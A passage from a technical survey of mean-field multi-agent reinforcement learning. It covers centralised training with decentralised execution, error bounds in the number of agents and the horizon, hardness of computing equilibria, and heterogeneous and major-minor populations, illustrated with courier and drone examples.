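Gu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a data network in which N senders share one link, with N ranging from 5 to 100. Each sender's state is its number of unsent packets, and its action is a sending rate. The link can carry an average rate of 0.4 per sender. If the average rate F exceeds 0.4, each sender loses its packets with probability (F − 0.4)/F and must resend them. The reward increases with the amount sent and decreases with delays and losses.

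Below 35 senders, the best method was Deep PPQ, a multi-agent learning method whose performance worsened as N grew. MFC-K-Q beat all three competitors above 40 senders according to the paper's results section, or above 50 according to its abstract. Gu (2023), *Mean-Field Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also gives 40. PCC-VIVACE, a decentralised congestion-control algorithm, did worst. The fourth method, an earlier mean-field Q-learning algorithm that rounds each distribution to the nearest grid point, performed about as well as MFC-K-Q without its kernel. With 65 or more senders, the best kernel raised the average reward to 1.4, from 1.07 with rounding.

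The crossover at 40 or 50 senders is specific to this task and the methods compared. The two mean-field methods also trained on a simulator of the infinite population, so their training did not include the randomness of a finite one. The convergence theorem does not explain the success either, because the experiment exceeds the theorem's limit of 1 on γ(2L + 1). When F is just above 0.4, a small increase in F raises the loss probability by 2.5 times that increase. In the smallest version of the problem, where senders hold and send at most one packet, this makes L at least 1.25. The experiment used γ = 0.5, so γ(2L + 1) is at least 1.75.

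MFC-K-Q still relies on a central controller at execution. At every step, the controller observes the empirical distribution, looks up the best rule and passes it to the senders. Each sender then applies the rule itself, but the scheme works only if the controller can count and reach all the senders in time. Gu's thesis also develops a variant for networks of states, such as neighbouring zones of a city. Training in this variant collects information only from nearby states, and each agent's finished policy depends only on that agent's current state.

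### Computing the population's path in advance

*Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (Cui, Hauck and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do without the controller at execution. It starts from a Dec-POMDP in which the agents are exchangeable and influence one another only through the empirical distribution of their states. Each agent receives an observation y, which may reveal only part of its state and surroundings. All the agents share one rule that maps the latest observation to action probabilities and may change over time. The paper simplifies this problem in three steps.

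The first step is to take the limit of infinitely many agents. The mean field then follows a deterministic equation like the planner's transition above, except that it also averages over what an agent in each state might observe.

Second, they let the rule depend on the mean field as well, so an agent chooses its action with probability π(a | y, μ). This can't improve the result if the agent knows the time, because the rule and the starting distribution μ₀ determine the whole path μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … through the equation. Substituting this path into the rule gives an equally good rule that depends only on the observation and the time.

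Third, they treat the choice of rule as a single-agent problem. An upper-level policy looks at μ and selects a lower-level rule, which maps observations to action probabilities, for everyone to use at that step. The Bellman equation applies again, and if the number of actions is finite, some deterministic upper-level policy that does not change over time is optimal. (It has to be deterministic because agents acting separately could not reproduce a shared random choice.)

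Going back through the steps turns the upper-level policy into a timetable. Suppose that 80% of the couriers start at A, that at most a quarter of the couriers at a depot can leave at each step, and that moving is free. The planner's best policy produces this path:

| Step | Computed fraction at A | Probability of leaving A | Probability of leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.167 | 0 |
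| 2 and later | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Each courier stores the two right-hand columns and needs to know only the time and its own location. With 100 couriers, the number at A after two steps averages 50, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Any deviation from 50 goes uncorrected because nobody observes it.

A wrong starting distribution does more damage. If only 20 of the 100 couriers start at A, the same timetable leaves an average of 12.5 there. The reward 4x(1 − x) is then 0.44, whereas the couriers would have kept 0.64 by staying where they were. Cui and colleagues argue that designers often know the starting distribution, since they usually deploy a swarm for a well-defined task.

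The planner can also allow for poor observations. Suppose each courier misreads its own location 10% of the time, and there is no limit on departures. To reduce the share of couriers at A from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step, the planner tells couriers who *believe* they are at A to switch depots with probability 0.429 instead of 0.375. The higher probability makes up for the couriers at B who switch by mistake.

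This is far easier than solving a general Dec-POMDP, because the planner needs only the share of the population that sees each observation, which it can calculate. Cui and colleagues say that partial observation adds surprisingly little complexity to mean field control. Their claim does not contradict the NEXP result, because they cover a special class of problems and promise only near-optimal rules for large N. Their comparison also covers only agents that react to the latest observation. An agent that needs memory has to carry it as part of its state, which makes the distribution larger.

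### Training on a finite population

The three steps could serve as a recipe for solving the limit problem directly, but that requires a model of the dynamics. Cui and colleagues instead train on an ordinary simulation with N agents. At each step their algorithm, Dec-POMFPPO, does the following:

1. It feeds the current empirical distribution to the upper-level network, which outputs a probability distribution over the parameters of a lower-level rule.
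2. It draws one set of parameters and gives the resulting rule to all the agents.
3. Each agent applies the rule to its own observation and draws its own action.
4. The algorithm stores the distribution, the parameters, the reward and the next distribution.

PPO then updates the upper-level network, using a critic that estimates V(μ). After training, the upper-level policy stops exploring, and each agent receives its timetable of lower-level rules.

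Unlike MAPPO and IPPO, Dec-POMFPPO explores by comparing rules for the whole team. In the earlier ±1 example, one of 100 couriers needs about 1,600 trials to measure the effect of its own choice. Raising every courier's probability of the good action from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected total by 20, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so the difference often shows in a single trial. A larger population makes this kind of learning easier. With 10,000 couriers, the increase is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 100.

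The theory concerns an infinite population, so training on a finite one might not improve the intended objective. Cui and colleagues prove that, if the policies and the model satisfy Lipschitz conditions, the policy gradient of the N-agent training system approaches the gradient of the limit problem as N grows. The theorem does not show that following the gradient leads to the best policy, and the practical algorithm uses PPO's updates, which only approximate the gradient.

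The Lipschitz conditions also affect how the network represents a distribution over continuous positions. A histogram jumps when an agent crosses from one bin to the next. Dec-POMFPPO uses a smooth kernel around each of a set of reference points, so an agent's contribution changes gradually as it moves. This also saves computation in spaces with many dimensions. In a task where 50 agents have to gather in one place, Cui and colleagues measured the time for one training step:

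| Dimensions | Kernels | Histogram | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 s | 5.7 s | 147 s |
| 5 | 8.3 s | 76 s | 147 s |

The histogram gave better results in two and three dimensions because it had more points, which gave finer control. In higher dimensions it eventually stopped learning.

### Synchronising and flocking

The main tests come from the physics of collective behaviour. In the Kuramoto model, the task is to synchronise oscillators at fixed positions. In the Vicsek model, it is to align the headings of agents moving across a surface. Each agent sees only how its neighbours' phases or headings differ from its own. The measure of success is the *polar order parameter*, which is the length of the average of all the agents' headings when each is drawn as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 if all the agents point the same way and 0 if their arrows cancel out. For 200 random headings it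 is typically about 0.06.

With 200 agents, Dec-POMFPPO reached an order parameter above 0.9 in the Vicsek model on all four surfaces tested, and almost 0.99 on a torus, where an agent that leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one. When Cui and colleagues rewarded agents for pointing in different directions, the order parameter fell to the order of 0.01, lower than random headings would give. In the Kuramoto model, training was unstable and the agents aligned less well, even though this model is the Vicsek model without movement. Cui and colleagues suggest that movement may help the agents align over time.

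They describe their results as "usually on par" with IPPO and MAPPO at 200 agents, based on three training runs per method. The reasons to use the planner are therefore its guarantees and shorter training steps rather than better final behaviour. The comparison may also favour IPPO and MAPPO. Each agent can see its neighbours' headings and correct its own, so agents can learn a simple, good local rule without a planner.

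Other tests are more directly relevant to the theory. A rule trained with 200 agents also worked with 25, 50 and 100, and performance quickly approached its limit as the number of agents rose. Replacing the upper-level policy with a precomputed timetable made little difference. On the torus, the agents aligned when they used the timetable's first rule at every step. That rule also worked from starting distributions that training had not included, although agents that were close together and nearly aligned at the start drifted apart before aligning again. Unlike the couriers in the timetable example, these agents react to their neighbours at every step, which probably explains why a wrong starting distribution did less harm.

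Cui and colleagues then trained the same system without showing the mean field to the upper-level network. PPO learned nothing useful, even though the previous test had shown that a single fixed rule could solve the task. This is the paper's clearest evidence for centralised training, because seeing the mean field made it easier to find a good rule, which the agents could then follow without it.

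*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems (2018)* also trains centrally, but its agents still use a summary of their neighbours at execution. Each agent's network averages learned features of the neighbours it can see and uses the result to choose an action. The agents need no timetable, but they must be able to observe their neighbours.

### One rule for all times

A timetable needs a known start and a shared clock. Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-field Games*, avoid both by looking for a single local rule that never changes. If all the agents keep following such a rule, the population often settles at a *stationary* distribution z, which the rule leaves unchanged:

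z = Φ(z, π)

They judge each rule by the reward it earns when the population is already at its stationary distribution. If θ stands for the rule's parameters and J for this reward, the slope that a team should follow has two parts:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂z)(dz/dθ)

The first part is the new rule's effect on an agent while the population stays the same. The second is the effect of the population change that the new rule causes. Self-interested agents consider only the first part.

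The earlier waiting-time example, where the wait is z hours at A and one hour at B, shows the difference. If each courier goes to A with probability θ every day, then z = θ, and the reward is J = −[θz + (1 − θ)]. The first part of the slope is 1 − z and the second is −θ. At the team's optimum, θ = 0.5, these are 0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel. A self-interested learner still sees a gain there from going to A more often.

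Subramanian and Mahajan give a learning algorithm for each case. The team algorithm changes the rule's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and compares the rewards that the two changed rules earn, each at the stationary distribution it produces. The algorithms converge under technical conditions, but only to points where the relevant slope is zero, which need not be the best rule overall.

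Judging a rule only at its stationary distribution ignores how long the population takes to reach it. Suppose couriers leave either depot with probability u at each step, each move reduces a courier's reward by 1, and the reward before that reduction is again 4x(1 − x). The stationary split is even for any u above 0, and a share u of the couriers moves at every step, so the stationary reward is 1 − u, which favours the smallest possible u. But with u = 0.001, a population that starts with 80% at A needs about 350 steps to get halfway to an even split. A single rule is therefore best suited to systems that run for much longer than they take to settle.

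### The theory in 2026

Carmona and Laurière sum up mean field reinforcement learning as "centralized learning leading to decentralized execution". Their general policies take as inputs an agent's own state, the current population distribution and any random signal the planner shares with everyone. Execution is decentralised in the sense that each agent draws its own action, but the agents can act without communicating only if they can compute or observe the distribution.

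The theory is most complete for *linear-quadratic* problems, where states are vectors that change linearly and costs are quadratic. In these problems the population affects an agent only through its mean state m and mean action. The optimal local rule is

a = −K(s − m) − Lm

where K and L are matrices that training has to find. The first term corrects an agent's distance from the mean, and the second steers the mean itself. Without common noise, the same matrix multiplies the mean at every step. In one dimension, if the multiplier is 0.5 and the mean starts at 8, it goes through 4, 2 and 1. Each agent can therefore calculate m from the starting mean and the time. With common noise, the agents would have to observe m or receive it from someone. Carmona and Laurière analyse policy-gradient methods for finding K and L, both with a simulator of the limit and with a simulator of N agents.

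For general problems, they give a convergent form of Q-learning on a grid of distributions. Training must keep revisiting the entire space of distributions and rules, so the method has the same difficulty with larger state spaces as MFC-K-Q. They remark that convergence guarantees are hard to prove for ordinary multi-agent learning and even harder in the mean-field setting.

They divide the total error of a trained policy into three parts: the error from replacing N agents with the limit, the error from using a grid, and the error left over from learning. For finite sets of states and actions, their main theorem on Q-learning bounds the last two if training uses an exact simulator of the limit. The first needs a separate analysis.

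## How the error depends on the number of agents and the length of the task

A real population departs from the mean field because every agent makes its own random moves. Each step adds new randomness, and the dynamics either enlarge or shrink the earlier deviations. If the deviations grow, the mean field may be inaccurate over a long task even when the population is huge.

### From one step to many

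The distance between two distributions is the sum of their absolute differences over all states. If 52% of the couriers are at A and the mean field puts 50% there, the distance is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. When N agents move independently, the average distance between the resulting distribution and the expected one is at most c/√N. This bound holds with c = √(S − 1) for S states, so c = 1 for two depots.

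Under a given policy, the population update turns one distribution into the next. Its Lipschitz constant L limits how far it can stretch a difference: two populations a distance d apart are at most Ld apart one step later. The average distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field therefore satisfies

new error ≤ L × old error + c/√N

If the random starting positions count as the first draw, the error at the last of H steps is at most

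(c/√N)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = c(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N)

For L = 1 the sum is simply H. With c = 1, keeping this bound below 0.1 takes the following number of agents.

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,130 | 2,500 | 17,400 |
| 20 | about 2,400 | 40,000 | 4.4 billion |
| 40 | 2,500 | 160,000 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

At L = 0.8, old errors fade, and 2,500 agents are enough for any horizon. At L = 1, errors add up, and the required number of agents grows with the square of the horizon. At L = 1.5, each extra step eventually multiplies the required number by 2.25. The couriers who reacted fully to the previous day's crowding had L = 1, and those who reacted half as strongly had L = 0.5, which is why only the first group drifted far from an even split.

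The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel. For two depots and a roughly linear update, the typical error (its root mean square) stays below 0.1 over 20 steps with about 280 agents at L = 0.8, 2,000 at L = 1 and 900 million at L = 1.5. These numbers are far smaller than the bound requires, but at L = 1.5 the error still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

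The error in expected reward can be even smaller, of order 1/N, if the reward and the dynamics change smoothly with the population, because deviations in opposite directions then nearly cancel. The reward 4x(1 − x) was an example. The error is larger when the reward has a kink. If 10,000 couriers toss fair coins, the reward −|x − 0.5| averages −0.004, while the mean field predicts 0. Bounds that assume only Lipschitz continuity have to allow for kinks, so they shrink like 1/√N.

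### What one agent could gain

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, use this recursion to bound exploitability. In their setting, N self-interested agents all follow an equilibrium policy of the limit game, which depends only on an agent's own state and the time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and both rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the population's distribution. The exploitability is then at most of order

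H³/√N if L = 1, and H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N) otherwise.

The case L = 1 shows where the cube comes from. After h steps, the population's error has grown in proportion to h. This error changes the deviating agent's own chances of reaching each state, and those changes add up to order h². Summing their effect on the reward over all H steps gives H³. Doubling the horizon can therefore require 64 times as many agents for the same guarantee.

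Training rarely finds an exact equilibrium. If the policy still has exploitability δ in the limit game, the bound for N agents rises by 2δ.

The constants in the full theorem are larger than necessary. Yardim and colleagues use c = 1.25S, which for two evenly used depots is about three times the true sampling error. Their general formula for L is K + Kₛ/2 + Kₐ/2, where K measures how strongly an agent's transitions depend on the population, and Kₛ and Kₐ measure how strongly they depend on its own state and action. Kₛ and Kₐ can each be as large as 2, so the formula can give L = 2 even when the population has no effect on transitions and the true L is at most 1. Over 20 steps, this overestimate of L inflates the error bound far more than c does.

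### A game that amplifies chance

The exponential growth is real in some games. Yardim and colleagues prove this with an example that has two actions and six states. The agents start at Left or Right with equal probability and then alternate between two kinds of step:

1. Each agent chooses A or B and moves to a state that records its side and its choice. These records account for the other four states.
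2. Each agent collects a reward and returns to Left or Right. If x is the fraction of agents who were at Left, each agent goes to Left with probability 0.5 + 8(x − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. Its actions do not affect this move.

In the limit of infinitely many agents, x starts at exactly 0.5 and stays there. In a finite population, x starts slightly off 0.5 by chance, and each two-step round multiplies the difference by about eight. With 10,000 agents, a typical starting value is 0.505. Without further chance effects, the next values are 0.54, 0.82 and 1, after which all the agents stay together in every round. With a million agents, a typical path is 0.5005, 0.504, 0.532, 0.756 and 1, so x reaches 1 only one round later than with 10,000.

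The rewards make this collapse costly. Apart from two small terms that make the equilibrium unique, A pays the fraction of agents on the agent's own side and B pays the fraction on the other side, each divided by the larger of the two fractions. At an even split both pay 1, and in equilibrium the agents choose between them with equal probability. Once everyone is on the same side, A pays 1 and B pays 0. The equilibrium policy then earns 0.5 per round, while an agent who always chooses A earns 1. (One line in the appendix has the deviating agent choose B at Right, which would earn nothing after a collapse there. The version for endless tasks correctly has A on both sides.)

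Over 20 steps, or ten rounds, the limit predicts a total reward of 10. On the path described for 10,000 agents, the equilibrium policy earns about 6.0, and always choosing A would earn about 9.8.

The proof must allow for new random draws in every round, so it relies on fivefold growth instead of eightfold. With probability at least 9%, the initial imbalance is large enough and then grows at least this fast until everyone is on one side. Yardim and colleagues conclude that either N is at least of order 2^H, or exploitability is at least of order H, the highest order possible in a game with rewards between 0 and 1. They also say that a more complicated example raises the required number of agents to nearly L^H, where L now measures how strongly individual transitions respond to the population.

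The guaranteed loss starts late. If the two small reward terms are negligible, the proof gives an exploitability of at least

H/4 − 24 − (5/9) log₅ N

This is positive only from about 109 steps with 10,000 agents, and from about 115 steps with a million. The typical paths suggest that the damage begins within ten steps.

For long horizons, the finite game does have a good solution. Yardim and colleagues point to a policy that stays the same at every step and has exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/H. Solving the limit game does not reveal this policy, because the collapse that makes it attractive never happens there.

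### Endless tasks

With a discount factor γ and no final step, Yardim and colleagues study stationary equilibria, in which the policy is optimal as long as the population stays at that policy's stationary distribution. If the population update never enlarges differences, exploitability is at most of order

1 / ((1 − γ)³√N)

Here 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon, which explains the cube. For two states, Lipschitz constants of 1, γ = 0.9 and 10,000 agents, the explicit bound is about 47, although no agent's total reward can exceed 10. The bound falls to 1 at about 22 million agents. The theorem establishes the rate at which the error shrinks, but its bound is too loose to be much use for populations of ordinary size.

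If the update can enlarge differences, even the 1/√N rate can fail. For any γ above about 0.71, a modified six-state game has exploitability at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√N as N grows.

| γ | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

In this proof, the imbalance takes about log₂ N steps to become large, which is 20 steps for a million agents. With γ = 0.99, discounting has by then reduced a reward to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 of its original value. A larger population only delays the loss, and when γ is close to 1, the delay barely reduces it. This theorem is also somewhat weaker than the finite-horizon one because one of its small reward terms is chosen to suit N, whereas the finite-horizon theorem uses the same game for every population size.

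### When the lower bounds disappear

Both counterexamples rely on transitions that respond strongly to the population. If transitions do not depend on the population, agents who follow the same fixed policy remain independent, and the error stays at c/√N however long the task lasts. With c = 1, 100 agents are then enough to keep the error to 0.1, whereas the general bound with L = 1 required 40,000 agents for a 20-step task.

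The rewards may still depend on the crowd. In a model described by Guo and Laurière, people walk across a grid towards a target and dislike crowded cells, but the crowd does not affect where a step takes them. For games of this kind, Guo and Laurière prove that if the rewards are continuous, the most an agent can gain by switching to another policy based on time and its own state approaches zero as the number of agents grows, but their theorem does not give the rate.

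Traffic and epidemics are harder to fit into this class. In Guo and Laurière's traffic model, congestion determines how long a driver has to wait on a road. In their epidemic model, a susceptible person who socialises becomes infected with probability wy, where y is the infected share of the population, and an infected person recovers with probability p. If everyone socialises, the infected share follows

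y′ = (1 − p)y + w(1 − y)y

Suppose w = 0.4 and p = 0.2. Each step then multiplies a small difference by 1.2 near y = 0 and by 0.8 near the steady level, y = 0.5. The mean field is therefore much more reliable for an established epidemic than for the first few cases. An outbreak that begins with one infected person dies out early about 45% of the time, even in a very large population, but the equation always predicts growth.

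The Lipschitz constant L is set by the worst distribution that could arise, so a single value can hide this difference. A bound based only on the distributions the population passes through can be much tighter. In the six-state game it is no tighter, because the mean field is at the distribution where the update amplifies differences most.

Another possible remedy is to let policies depend on the current distribution. Guo and Laurière describe research that aims to handle different starting distributions with a single policy of this kind. An agent with such a policy can respond to an imbalance, but it needs information about the whole population at execution.

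All these results concern how well an equilibrium of the limit game works with N agents. Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples in the opposite direction, where the equilibria of finite games do not converge to mean-field equilibria as N grows. Solving the limit game may therefore miss some equilibria that a real population could reach.

### An accurate limit can still be hard to solve

The size of the limit game does not depend on N, but solving it may still be hard. Yardim and colleagues show this using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The hardest problems in the class, called *PPAD-complete*, include finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Researchers conjecture that none of them can be solved in polynomial time.

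Yardim and colleagues prove that three mean-field problems are PPAD-complete:

- finding a distribution that a given policy leaves nearly unchanged;
- finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-step game whose transitions do not depend on the population;
- finding one when the rewards are also linear in the population's distribution, if the required accuracy is part of the problem.

Their proof for linear rewards turns a two-player game into a population game. For the two couriers who want to meet but prefer different depots, half of the population starts in a state that represents courier 1 and the other half in a state that represents courier 2. Each agent chooses a depot in the first step. In the second, it earns that choice's average reward against the choices of the other half. An equilibrium of the population game gives an equilibrium for the original two couriers. The construction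 needs two starting states plus one state for each choice available to each player, so six in this example.

In the two equilibrium problems, transitions do not depend on the population. The mean field is most accurate in such games, so accuracy and easy computation require separate assumptions. The hardness also concerns the worst case. With linear rewards, it does not rule out an algorithm that is fast at moderate accuracy and slows down only when the required error is tiny.

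Several extra assumptions make the limit game easier to solve. If transitions do not depend on the population and rewards are *monotone*, roughly meaning that crowding makes a choice less attractive, idealised continuous-time versions of standard learning methods converge to an equilibrium. For stationary games, many algorithms rely on an update that shrinks differences and on *regularisation*, often a bonus for choosing actions at random. According to Yardim and colleagues, this bonus must be large and leaves a lasting bias in the computed equilibrium.

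Guo and Laurière describe another class, *potential* games, where the population's effect on every agent's reward comes from the slope of a single function. For example, if crowding reduces an agent's reward by λm, where m is the share of all agents that are in the same state and take the same action, the function is −λ/2 times the sum of the squared shares. Finding an equilibrium can then reduce to maximising this function together with the ordinary rewards, which is often much easier than searching for a fixed point.

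### Cooperative teams

The exploitability bounds and the hardness results for finding equilibria concern self-interested agents, so they do not show that a planner's policy is bad for a team. Some of the underlying results do apply to teams, because they don't involve rewards. A population with the six-state dynamics collapses to one side whatever rewards its members receive, and a planner who judges rules by their stationary distribution may find that distribution hard to compute.

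Suppose a team has the six-state dynamics and earns 4x(1 − x) in each round. The limit predicts a total of 10 over ten rounds, but the team earns about 2.6 on the path described for 10,000 agents. The policy does not cause this shortfall, because no action affects the movement between Left and Right. If actions could counteract the imbalance, the planner would still have to observe it first, because a timetable computed in advance from the limit would not adjust to it.

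For cooperative control with identical agents, Gu and colleagues prove a bound in the same paper as their Q-learning algorithm. With S states and k actions, the average reward per agent differs from its value in the limit by at most order

(√S + √k) / √N

The two terms reflect the random spread of the agents over states and over actions. If the error is at most e for every policy the planner considers, the policy that is best in the limit has a value within 2e of the best policy's value when the real team uses it. The factor of 2 arises because the limit can overestimate the value of the policy it selects by e and underestimate the value of the real team's best policy by e.

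Without its constant, this expression falls to 0.1 at 800 agents if there are two states and two actions, and at 2,000 agents if there are five of each. On a map with 10,000 cells and five possible moves, it takes about a million agents.

The bound requires the discount factor to outweigh the growth of errors:

γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1

L_P bounds how strongly transitions respond to the population, and L_Π bounds how strongly the planner's rule responds to it. If the rule ignores the population, L_Π is zero and the condition is the same one the Q-learning algorithm needed to converge. For γ = 0.99, L_P must then be below 0.005.

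Few practical problems meet this condition, but errors can be kept from accumulating without it. Suppose moving is free and a fraction x > 0.5 of the couriers is at A. The planner can tell each courier there to leave with probability 1 − 0.5/x, which produces an even split on average. Near x = 0.5 this probability changes twice as fast as x, so L_Π is at least 2, and the condition fails for every γ above 1/3. Yet the rule removes the whole expected imbalance in a single step, so old errors do not accumulate. The condition fails here because it limits how strongly the rule can react to the population, even when the reaction corrects errors.

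*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) extends the cooperative bounds to populations with several classes of agent. It also gives a learning algorithm based on the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each update to how much it would change the action probabilities. If the mean-field error is e, the algorithm finds a policy within order e of the team's best, using about 1/e³ samples. With a single class, e shrinks like 1/√N. Going from 100 to 10,000 agents cuts the error bound to a tenth of its size, but reaching that accuracy takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

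### Continuous states

The sampling error grows with the number of states, S. Since c is about √S, the number of agents needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to S. A grid with ten cells per dimension has 10 states in one dimension, 100 in two and 10,000 in four. Keeping the error of a single random draw below 0.1 then takes up to 900, 9,900 and about a million agents, respectively.

Continuous positions have no natural grid, and a finer grid always has more cells. It makes more sense to measure how far agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The number of dimensions still matters, because the agents cannot reproduce a smooth distribution in finer detail than the gaps between them. If N agents spread out over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, neighbours are typically about N^(−1/d) apart. With 10,000 agents, this gap is about 0.0001 on a line,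 0.01 on a square and 0.1 in four dimensions.

Yardim and colleagues list a 2013 result by René Carmona and François Delarue for continuous-time games, in which exploitability is at most of order N^(−1/(d+4)) for N agents in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, a bound of 0.1 requires a million agents in two dimensions and 100 million in four, compared with 100 at a rate of 1/√N. Halving the bound in two dimensions requires 64 times as many agents, compared with four times as many at 1/√N.

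The dimension matters less if the agents respond to only a few averages. For 10,000 independent agents in a cube with sides of length 1, each coordinate of their mean position has a standard deviation of at most 0.005, whether the cube has two dimensions or twenty. If the rewards and dynamics depend on the population only through that mean, the sampling error is again of order 1/√N, though the dynamics can still increase it at each step.

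## Populations whose members differ or meet only some of the others

The error bounds so far assume exchangeable agents who all respond to the same population. Some real couriers may ride bicycles while others drive vans, and each may notice only the colleagues on their own streets. In both cases it matters which agent is which, and the overall share of couriers at each depot doesn't include that information.

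### One distribution for each class

When agents differ, the usual approach is to sort them into classes, also called types, and keep one distribution per class. The agents within a class must be exchangeable, but each class can have its own rewards, transitions and local rule. Mondal and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing service whose vehicles differ in capacity and whose drivers differ in how they search for passengers.

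Their bound for cooperative agents depends on how the classes influence one another. Suppose there are K classes with N₁, …, N_K agents and N agents in total, and that each agent has S states and k actions. If agents respond to the share of the *whole population* that belongs to a given class and is in a given state, the error in the average reward is at most of order

(√S + √k) × (√N₁ + … + √N_K) / N

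If they respond to the distribution *within* each class, it is at most of order

(√S + √k) × (1/√N₁ + … + 1/√N_K)

With a single class, both expressions reduce to the bound for identical agents. For 10,000 agents in classes of equal size, the factors that depend on the classes are as follows:

| Classes | Agents in each | Response to shares of the whole population | Response to shares within each class |
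|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 316 |

The gain disappears when there are many small classes, because random variation averages out only within a class. If every class has ten members, the first factor is 1/√10, or about 0.32, for any N. Adding agents helps only if they belong to the existing classes. Mondal and colleagues therefore warn that mean field control may be a poor approximation for a very diverse population.

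The two columns differ because a small class has much more effect when agents respond to fractions within it than when they respond to its share of the whole population. Suppose there are 9,900 bicycle couriers and 100 vans. If the cyclists respond to the vans at depot A as a share of all couriers, that share never exceeds 1%, so its random changes hardly matter. The first factor is then 0.011, almost the same as for a single class. If the cyclists respond to the fraction of the vans that are at A, that fraction is an average over only 100 vehicles, so the second factor is 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the vans.

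The bounds also limit how strongly transitions may respond to the population. With a discount factor of 0.9 and local rules that ignore the population, the Lipschitz constant of the transitions must be below 0.056 in the first case, the same limit as for identical agents. In the second case it must be below 0.056/K, which is 0.0056 for ten classes.

The theory for identical agents still applies to a population with several classes if each agent's state includes its class. A van at A is then in a different state from a bicycle at A, and the agents are exchangeable again. There are now KS states instead of S, so the √(S/N) in the bound for identical agents becomes √(KS/N), which agrees with the first formula when the classes are equally large.

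Dividing the population into more classes makes the planning problem larger. For couriers with two depots and two actions, the planner's grid had about 1,000 points at a spacing of 0.1. With five classes it would have about 10¹⁵. The policy-gradient algorithm of Mondal and colleagues avoids the grid by tracking one representative agent per class. Given their states and the distribution, the representatives choose actions independently, which keeps the complexity from growing exponentially with the number of classes, K.

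### Agents who are nearly alike

Sorting agents into classes is wasteful if they differ only slightly, since 1,000 taxi drivers with slightly different tastes would form 1,000 classes. For games between self-interested agents, Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead replace the real agents with an average one and bound the resulting error. They average the rewards and transitions over all the agents and over all orderings of the others. They then extend the result smoothly to distributions that no finite population can produce, which gives an ordinary mean field game.

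Two numbers measure how far the real game is from this average. The largest difference between any agent's transition probabilities and the average ones is α, and the largest difference in rewards is β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of H steps, an equilibrium of the averaged game has exploitability in the real game of at most order

(1/√N + α) × H²(1 − L^H)/(1 − L) + βH

where L is again the Lipschitz constant of the population update. Differences in rewards add up only linearly over time. Differences in transitions accumulate like sampling error, and grow exponentially with the horizon if L is above 1. Constants aside, α = 0.1 does as much damage as having only 100 agents, and α = 0.01 as much as having 10,000. Beyond that point, extra agents barely improve the bound.

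The theorem holds for any α and β, but it is not very informative when they are large. Suppose half the couriers earn 1 at A and nothing at B, and the other half earn the reverse. The average courier earns 0.5 at either depot, so β = 0.5. Every policy is an equilibrium of the averaged game, even one that sends everyone to A, where half the couriers could each gain 1 by switching to B. Splitting the couriers into two classes by where they earn would represent this game exactly.

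Yardim and He tested a shared policy on games with 1,000 or 2,000 slightly different agents. In a version of rock-paper-scissors and an epidemic model, α and β were at most about 0.1. The shared policy quickly reached low exploitability, whereas agents that each learned a separate policy struggled to converge. Separate policies could in principle fit the real game better, but each is trained on far less experience.

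In a taxi game, a shared PPO network learned faster and ended with higher rewards when it did not receive the driver's number as an input, even though such an index can help agents that share a network split up. The convergence theorem for the learning algorithm is narrower than the experiments, because it requires transitions that do not depend on the population, which rules out contagion.

The averaged game is also useful only if no player is dominant, meaning that one agent's move changes another agent's rewards and transition probabilities by at most order 1/N. If a single agent can change them by a fixed amount, the Lipschitz constants in the bound grow with N.

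### One influential agent among many

A dominant agent has to be modelled separately. *Major-minor* models divide the population into many minor agents, which matter only through their distribution, and one or a few major agents, which the planner tracks individually. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of drones that collect packages and unload them at a moving truck, and of cars that obey traffic lights.

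If the truck stops at square A or B with equal probability and all the drones fly to it, the fraction of drones at A is either 0 or 1, however many drones there are. The same happened with the couriers who followed a radio announcement. The fraction becomes predictable once the truck's position is known.

The planner's state is therefore a pair: the truck's state y and the drones' distribution μ. At each step the planner picks an action b for the truck and a local rule π for the drones, and the distribution moves to

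μ′ = Φ(μ, π, y, b)

This update is deterministic in the limit of infinitely many drones, but the truck's next state may still be random. If the transitions, rewards and policies are Lipschitz and the drones have finitely many states, the approximation error shrinks like 1/√N because the model keeps the truck's randomness instead of averaging it away.

Nobody can compute the path of μ in advance, so the drones can no longer follow a fixed timetable at execution. A drone can still calculate μ as it goes if it knows the starting distribution and the planner's policy and observes every state and action of the truck. Otherwise it must observe μ or receive it from someone.

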